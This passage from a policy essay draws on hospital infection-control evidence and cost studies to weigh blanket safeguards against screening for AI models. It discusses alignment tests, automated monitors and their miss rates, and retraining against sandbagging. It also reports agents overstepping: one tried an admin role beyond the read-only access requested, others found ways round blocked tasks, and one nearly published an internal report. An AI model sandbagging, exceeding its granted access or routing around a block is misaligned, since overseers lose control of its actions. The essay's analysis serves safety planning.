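These figures are also a rare direct measure of how much a warning changes behaviour. In the earlier arithmetic, compliance might rise from 40 to 80 percent once staff knew a case was risky. Here glove use was 82 percent with a warning and 72 percent without. At those rates, a blanket rule protects more contacts than targeting unless the test detects more than about 88 percent of carriers. The comparison is imperfect because staff knew that patients awaiting results might also be carriers, and an observer was watching.

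Slow test results may also explain the trial's disappointing result. The blog post _STAR*ICU study published_ (2011) argued that faster results would not have reduced transmission. This is plausible, since staff were supposed to wear gloves while waiting for results, but the trial did not test it. MDedge contrasts the trial with another programme that also combined screening, barriers and an effort to change staff culture. MRSA transmission fell there, so one trial does not rule out screening.

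### Effort at each contact

One possible conclusion is that a universal measure works when a hospital builds it into routine care and fails when it requires extra effort from staff at every contact. A daily wash is a scheduled task that a nurse can tick off, while putting on a gown at every doorway interrupts the work many times a shift.

The outcomes fit this account, but the compliance figures don't, because staff wore gloves and gowns as required 86 percent of the time, about as often as they gave the decolonising treatments. Both trials checked on staff regularly, which may have hidden a difference that would appear in ordinary use, as it seemed to in hospitals that isolated many patients. Thom and colleagues also found that 87 percent of staff followed the routine for entering a room when it had one step, compared with 41 percent when it had two. Part of that gap is inevitable, because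 two steps give staff two chances to fail.

A better explanation may be that chlorhexidine reduces the bacteria on patients and in their surroundings, so it still helps when a nurse forgets her gloves, whereas a glove protects one contact, and only if worn. REDUCE MRSA is therefore better evidence for reducing the hazard itself than for blanket rules in general. The treatment also has to suit the hazard. *Patient Isolation Precautions* reports that a review and a later trial found no such benefit from decolonisation against VRE or another group of resistant gut bacteria.

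Double gloving takes surgeons less repeated effort, because a surgeon puts on the second pair at the start and is protected throughout the operation, whoever the patient is. *Should double gloving be standard practice in OR?* reports Julie Gerberding's analysis of 6,396 gloves from 200 procedures at San Francisco General Hospital, in which a second pair reduced punctures of the inner glove two- to fivefold. The chief of surgery required double gloving, according to the same article.

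### Whether a warning prevents accidents

Gerberding also led the 1990 study that Williams and colleagues cite, which looked at surgery at the same hospital. Surgical teams came into contact with blood in 6.4 percent of 1,307 operations. Knowing that the patient had HIV or was at high risk of it made no difference to the rate.

This is a serious problem for targeting, which protects people only if they can act on the warning. But nobody assigned the warnings at random, and 84 exposures are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The teams may also have already been careful with every patient. Beltrami and colleagues list four other surgical studies in which staff had contact with blood in 28 to 50 percent of operations, though the studies differed in their methods and types of surgery.

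Staff believe that warnings help. In *Behaviors and Attitudes of Polish Health Care Workers*, almost all respondents said they worked more carefully on patients they knew to be infected. They may have taken more care and still had just as many accidents. In one study that Beltrami and colleagues list, 73 percent of injuries from sharp instruments were related to stitching, which a surgeon has to do whatever the patient's test result.

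Engineers who know that a model has failed an alignment test may likewise read its work more carefully. But this reduces harm only if they can recognise a dangerous action, and most of Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

### What carries over to AI

The main lesson from REDUCE MRSA is that a broad measure can prevent harms that nobody thought to test for. Like an MRSA swab, an alignment test checks only for particular problems. Restricting what every model can access would limit the damage from faults that the tests did not cover, just as chlorhexidine reduced infections other than MRSA.

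The closest AI equivalent of decolonisation is the retraining Taylor and colleagues recommend to remove possible sandbagging without first finding out which models sandbag. Doctors know what chlorhexidine does to bacteria, but nobody has shown that any training reliably removes every kind of misalignment. A company that retrains all its models would therefore be wrong to relax its other safeguards afterwards.

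The size of the effects in hospitals cannot be used to estimate the size of the effects for AI models. Treating one patient also protects nearby patients, which adds to the benefit of treating everyone. There is no reason to expect the same added benefit between separate AI models.

AI companies may see something similar to the fall in room visits. If every use of a model required human approval, engineers might use the model less, or bundle many actions into one request that is harder to review. A company could easily measure these changes, and should do so before concluding from high compliance that the rule has worked.

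### The best case for each policy

A universal precaution is most attractive when it does little harm, works against several hazards and can start before any test result arrives. Universal decolonisation in intensive care met all these conditions. Recording AI models' activity and limiting their access also meet them, as long as the limits still let the models do their work.

Screening works best when the test is quick and the response to a positive result is strong. *Rapid screening and early precautions for carbapenem-resistant Acinetobacter baumannii carriers* studied a dangerous bacterium that resists some of the most powerful antibiotics. After hospital staff introduced a rapid test and isolated carriers early, transmission in intensive care fell from 35.2 to 20.9 cases per 1,000 patient-days. After adjustment, the reduction was 35 percent (confidence interval 3 to 56 percent). The study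 compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. An AI company would have a comparable case for screening if it had a fast, sensitive alignment test and withdrew every model that failed.

The third option is a mixed policy, with a common minimum and added precautions where the risk is higher. Bearman and colleagues argue that hospitals should pursue standard precautions relentlessly and reserve gloves and gowns for the patients most likely to benefit, based on the patient's condition, the procedures involved and the setting. They expect staff who wear this equipment less often to tire of it less and comply better. Malani, a commentator on the glove and gown trial, similarly suggested considering universal barriers in high-risk areas where MRSA was spreading, such as surgical units where many patients have newly implanted devices, according to CIDRAP.

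REDUCE MRSA also gives some support to a mixed policy. Hospitals in its universal group stopped screening but still isolated patients already known to carry MRSA. The most successful policy in the trial therefore combined precautions for every patient with extra ones for known carriers, and no group tested the universal precautions alone.

The evidence that upper tiers help is mixed. Bearman and colleagues describe a trial on 20 ordinary wards in four European hospitals, which compared isolating carriers of certain resistant gut bacteria with standard precautions alone. New cases occurred at almost identical rates, 6.0 and 6.1 per 1,000 patient-days. Test results reached the ward late for nearly two thirds of the carriers, so the trial may have understated the effect of prompt isolation. Fifteen other hospitals stopped isolating patients for MRSA and VRE without any rise in infections. But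 Bearman and colleagues caution that such studies were too small to measure infection rates well, and that many of the hospitals introduced other measures at the same time.

Untrusted by default already allows an AI company to use a mixed policy, such as adding human review for a model that has failed a test. The company could also add review for any model working on systems where a mistake would be hard to reverse. This second trigger matters more while the sensitivity of alignment tests is so uncertain, because engineers can usually tell whether a task could delete company data even when they cannot tell whether the model is misaligned.

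## Cost studies: what a blanket rule costs and who pays

Most of the money spent on a blanket rule goes to cases that would have been harmless anyway. In the early 1990s economists, doctors and employers disagreed about whether universal precautions were worth the expense, in large part because they counted different things. AI companies have published little about what their safeguards cost, but they face the same choices about what to count.

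### The price of gloves and time

A disposable glove costs about five US cents, according to *Using gloves wisely*. But the US uses 100 to 124 billion examination gloves a year, which at that price comes to $5 to $6 billion.

Universal precautions made some supply bills rise steeply. *The Impact of Recent Federal Administrative Rules on Army Dental Care* (Shulman, Lalumandier and colleagues, 1992) reports that infection control rose from 9 percent of the Indian Health Service's supply budget in Kansas and Oklahoma in 1985 to 34 percent in 1988. The best-known hospital study is Doebbeling and Wenzel's *The Direct Costs of Universal Precautions in a Teaching Hospital* (1990). It may be the source of a figure in a later paper, *The impact of the use of different types of gloves*, which reports that the precautions could raise a teaching hospital's overall costs by 92 percent, with gloves making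 up two thirds of the increase. That is not believable, because gloves and gowns would then cost nearly as much as everything else in the hospital. A 92 percent increase in spending on protective supplies would be plausible.

Shulman and colleagues also estimated what the OSHA rule cost the US Army's dental service per patient visit, in 1991 prices. It cost $0.22 for supplies and other running costs, $1.08 when they added equipment, with its cost spread over its lifetime, and $3.14 when they also added the time of staff and treatment rooms. The highest figure is fourteen times the lowest, mostly because it includes time. Two estimates for private dentists were higher, at $8.61 and $17.56, but they covered a practice's whole infection-control programme, much of which it would have needed without the rule.

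OSHA estimated that its rule would cost $813 million a year nationwide. When dentists and home-health employers challenged the rule in *American Dental Association v. Martin*, Judge Posner (1993) thought this estimate was surely too low. OSHA had counted the time staff spent washing their hands, changing gloves and using safer syringes, but apparently not putting on protective clothing. The employers had not tried to measure the missing time either, so Posner could not say how much it mattered. Even so, $813 million was less than half of one percent of the country's healthcare spending.

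The standard also requires paperwork unrelated to patient care, whether or not anyone wears gloves. PolicyRisk's *OSHA Seeks Feedback on Blood Safety Forms* reports an official estimate that this paperwork takes 7.9 million hours a year, or about ten hours for each of some 794,000 employers and other respondents.

Staff may also apply a precaution where the rule doesn't require it. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, set out to limit disposable gloves to procedures where evidence supported their use. In the following year, its orders fell from 11.1 to 7.4 million gloves and its spending on them fell from £289,000 to under £200,000, according to *Time to Hang Up the Gloves*. About a third of its gloves had therefore been used for tasks that the hospital judged did not need them.

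### What the money bought

Whether $813 million a year was too much depends on the benefit one divides it by:

| Benefit counted | Number a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infections among health workers, if the rule prevented all of them | about 2.4 | $340 million |
| Health workers' deaths from hepatitis B prevented | 113 to 129 | $6.3 to $7.2 million |
| The same, plus deaths among people those workers would have infected | 187 to 197 | $4.1 to $4.3 million |
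| Bloodborne infections prevented | 9,200 | $88,000 |

The number of HIV infections is based on the 24 cases confirmed in the decade to 1991, which Posner cites. Others certainly went unconfirmed, but even ten times as many infections would leave the cost at $34 million each. The numbers of deaths are OSHA's estimates, also from Posner's ruling, and the figure of 9,200 infections comes from Chanay (1993), *Preventing Occupational Exposure to Bloodborne Pathogens the Final Osha Standard*.

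Stock, Gafni and Bloch (1990) studied the cost per HIV infection prevented. Any rule that also protects against hepatitis B will look poor on that measure, which doesn't count the hepatitis B infections prevented, even though health workers caught hepatitis B far more often than HIV. *Universal pandemic precautions* (Weber, Babcock and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 17,000 hepatitis B infections among health workers in 1983 alone, compared with 58 confirmed cases of HIV caught at work between 1985 and 2013.

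The OSHA rule also made employers offer the hepatitis B vaccine free, and Posner noted that the vaccine would account for most of the deaths avoided. Even with hepatitis B counted, gloves and goggles may therefore have cost much more per death prevented than the average suggests. Nobody has published the actual split, but if the vaccine prevented 80 percent of the deaths and accounted for 10 percent of the spending, the other precautions would have cost about $19 million for each death they prevented.

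The table also leaves out the benefits of preventing nonfatal infections and injuries. About 99 people survive hepatitis B for each one who dies, and some of them have lasting liver damage. An injury costs money even when no infection follows. The hospital may have to pay for blood tests, preventive drugs and a visit to employee health or the emergency department, according to *Research reveals costs of blood exposures*.

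The cost of precautions per infected patient depends as much on prevalence as on which diseases are counted. *Literature reviews* summarises a 1995 study in which 71 of 1,062 major operations were on patients with HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C. If precautions cost $36 an operation, the hospital would spend about $540 for each operation on an infected patient. An HIV test alone would have found only 24 percent of those infected, so counting only HIV would raise the figure to about $2,250. If one patient in a thousand were infected, it would be $36,000. Given these numbers, CDC's exception for volunteer blood-donation centres, where infection was very rare, makes sense.

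Compliance affects both costs and benefits. In a study by Wong and colleagues, physicians' direct contacts with blood and other fluids fell by almost half when they began to use barriers more often. If staff ignore the rule, the hospital loses most of the benefit but also saves on gloves, so the supply cost of each prevented infection may not change much. Training and paperwork cost the same either way, so a widely ignored rule is poor value for money.

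OSHA did not have to resolve any of this. The law required it to show that the rule would materially reduce a significant risk without endangering the industry, and did not let it weigh the benefits against the costs. Posner could not weigh them either, but he thought $4 million per life saved was high without being irrational, particularly since these diseases kill people of working age.

### Why testing did not save money

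In *Preoperative HIV testing*, Lawrence, Gafni and Kroenke (1993) began from the view that universal precautions were "very expensive and not cost-effective". They asked whether hospitals could save money by testing patients before planned surgery and using the additional barriers only for those who tested positive. No trial had compared the two policies, so they assumed both prevented HIV equally well. They compared the lowest reasonable cost of testing with the highest reasonable cost of universal precautions.

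Testing still cost more, at $57 an operation compared with $36 for universal precautions. This was a strong result because every doubtful assumption about cost favoured testing, and planned surgery also leaves time to wait for test results. But it shows only that universal precautions were cheaper than testing, and both policies could have cost more than they were worth.

The result probably does not carry over to AI. A hospital has to test every patient, and each test is useful for only one operation or a short stay. An AI company tests a model once and can spread the cost over millions of sessions, while a blanket safeguard may add a cost to every action. Screening is therefore probably cheaper for AI, and the argument for a blanket rule has to be that tests miss some misaligned models.

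The advantage of screening also grows with the cost of the precaution. Screening would save little on gloves at ten cents a pair, but contact precautions cost far more. *Direct Costs of a Contact Isolation Day* (Roth, Hornung-Winter and colleagues, 2018) put their extra cost at a Swiss university hospital at $158.90 per patient per day, including extra work as well as materials. At that price, a full hospital with 500 beds would pay about $29 million a year to isolate everyone, but under $6 million to isolate only 20 percent of patients, the share under contact precautions in the Canadian survey.

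### What safeguards cost an AI company

Computing for automated checks is the easiest cost to estimate. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If we assume that checks add 5 percent, they would cost another $120 a day per researcher. OpenAI estimated that its own monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and at that rate checks would add $480.

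List prices overstate what the company pays to run its models. But a company that is short of chips also gives up the other work it could have done with the chips it uses for checks. If its capacity is fixed and checks add a fifth to the computing each task needs, it can do about a sixth less work.

A check can be much lighter than that. Anthropic says the one in Claude Code's auto mode uses "a small number of extra tokens" per action. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and price AI use.) In August 2026, the company stopped charging most subscribers for the check, which removed one reason to turn it off.

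Delay may cost more than computing, because an agent does nothing while it waits for approval. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode, which replaces human approval with an automated check, complete about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging into a project). If auto mode caused this difference, its benefit would exceed the cost of the check.

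But Anthropic compared people who had chosen auto mode with people who had not. The most productive programmers may have adopted it first, or people may have chosen it for work that produces many small changes. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. To measure the effect of auto mode, a company could switch it on for randomly chosen teams and compare their finished work with other teams' work. Even if that experiment found a benefit, it would only show that an automated check slows programmers less than constant human approval, because both groups would still be working with safeguards.

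Staff time on false alarms depends on the error rate. At the rate Anthropic published in March, the full check would wrongly block about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would take an engineer 80 minutes to review at two minutes each. The quick first judgment alone would wrongly block 850, which would take 28 hours. Approving all 10,000 actions by hand, at five seconds each, would take 14 hours, so an inaccurate automatic filter can take more staff time than it saves. In practice, the full check should require less than 80 minutes, since Claude usually finds another way to do a blocked task without asking anyone. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block.

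No company seems to have published how much work it loses by restricting what its models can access. Anthropic's staff now routinely give agents access that the company would have refused a year earlier, which suggests that they found the restrictions were blocking valuable work. A company could roughly estimate the loss by recording how many tasks fail or need a person because an agent lacks permission.

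The loss from withdrawing a model is the hardest to estimate. In a comment that thezvi quotes, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company took down a "well loved system" for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration", but OpenAI has not said how much work it lost. This loss is due more to screening than to a blanket rule, because a company withdraws a model when it has found a problem with that particular model. In the earlier example, more than half of the models that failed the alignment test were sound, so a company that withdrew every model that failed would lose mostly sound ones. Basic safeguards would have let it keep using them.

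### The break-even rule

A precaution that costs c in a given period is worth having when

q × r × L > c

where q is the chance of harm in that period without the precaution, r is the share of the harm that it prevents, and L is the size of the loss. The hospital dispute fits this formula. A higher prevalence of infection raises q, as does counting hepatitis B as well as HIV. Better compliance raises r. OSHA's critics and defenders could agree on the price of a glove and still reach opposite conclusions.

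Suppose an AI company spends $120 per researcher per day on automated checks. With 1,000 researchers and 250 working days, that comes to $30 million a year. Suppose also that the checks would halve the harm from a serious incident, which would otherwise cost $1 billion. They break even if the chance of such an incident is 6 percent a year. If the true chance is 1 percent, the checks prevent an expected $5 million of harm a year, for a net loss of $25 million. If it is 20 percent, they prevent an expected $100 million, for a net gain of $70 million.

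The company cannot easily find out which of these is closer to the truth. Five years without a serious incident would still be compatible with a q as high as 45 percent. The company would need 49 years without a serious incident to rule out a q above 6 percent with 95 percent confidence, and its models would have changed many times by then. Near misses and minor incidents can narrow the range only if they have the same causes as the serious ones.

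Break-even also depends on the other inputs. If the checks cost $480 a day, as they would at OpenAI's ratio, it rises to 24 percent. If the possible loss is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, it falls to 0.6 percent at the original price. A safeguard that caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would justify $30 million only if q were at least 22 percent. If the safeguard caught them as often as the automated check did, q would need to be about 3 percent.

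Because q is so uncertain, a company can be far more confident about cheap safeguards than expensive ones. Activity records that cost $1 million a year and prevented a tenth of the harm from a $1 billion incident would break even if q were 1 percent. Few people who take misalignment seriously would put the risk of such an incident much lower than that. Human review of every action is much harder to justify, because it costs a great deal and may prevent little.

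### Who pays and who benefits

So far L has meant the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A purely self-interested company will count only the part it expects to bear.

Posner wrote that he might have been inclined to leave much of the protection of health workers to the market, since they have a stronger incentive than the government to avoid infection at reasonable cost. Many employers adopted the precautions as soon as CDC recommended them, years before the law required it. But even in hospitals, self-interest did not cover all the harm. By OSHA's estimates, more than a third of the deaths the rule would prevent were among people whom infected workers would have gone on to infect.

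The burden also fell on the health workers at risk. *HIV in the Health Care Workplace* (Mike and Ostrowsky, 1991), a background paper for the US Congress, observes that nearly all the measures to protect health workers applied to the workers rather than the patients who might infect them. Policymakers had resisted compulsory tests for patients, mainly because of privacy and the severe social and economic consequences of being known to have HIV, but also because of late results and false negatives.

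After five patients of an infected Florida dentist turned out to have the same strain of HIV, public opinion quickly shifted toward testing health workers and restricting those who were infected. Investigators had tested more than 4,000 patients of other infected workers without finding another case that they could attribute to treatment. Despite public pressure, CDC declined to recommend compulsory tests. This suggests that a company whose model harms people outside it may come under pressure to prove that its models are safe, even if applying basic safeguards to all of them would protect people better.

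People are also less willing to take a test when a bad result would have severe consequences. Mike and Ostrowsky worried that surgeons who might lose their livelihood would prefer not to know whether they were infected. Posner made a similar point in defending OSHA's rule that only the worker should see the result of a blood test after an accident. An AI company that would have to withdraw a valuable model after a failed alignment test likewise has a reason not to test too thoroughly. If the model already runs under safeguards designed for a possibly misaligned model, a bad result is less disruptive and the company has less reason to avoid finding one.

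With AI, outsiders could bear most of the loss. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the victims were organisations that had no part in the tests. If the company in the earlier example would bear only a fifth of the $1 billion loss, the checks are worth $30 million to it only when q is above 30 percent. When q is between 6 and 30 percent, the checks would lose the company money even though they would benefit society as a whole.

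Competition widens this gap. A company that uses a sixth of its computing capacity for checks may release its next model later than a rival that uses none, and Anthropic has cited this kind of pressure as a reason for not promising to follow its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't. Hospitals had less to fear from the OSHA rule because it applied to their competitors too, and they could pass at least some of the cost on to patients and insurers. Posner noted that higher prices might lead some patients to go without care, a harm that OSHA had left out.

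Incidents are also expensive for the company that causes them, which may face lawsuits, lose customers and have to stop work while it investigates. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, or about 4 percent of a year. Checks that added 5 percent to the cost of that training would come close to paying for themselves if they prevented one such pause a year. Many accidents also hurt the company directly. Besides the shutdown on its computing cluster, Anthropic describes two more actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One would have published an internal report on a public website, and the other would have used a role with full administrative control when someone had asked only for read-only access to billing. Anthropic picked these examples to promote the product, but it would have been the main victim in each.

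This reply is convincing for fairly common accidents that a company can survive. It is much weaker for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion whose model caused $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so its own interest would justify far less protection than the danger does.
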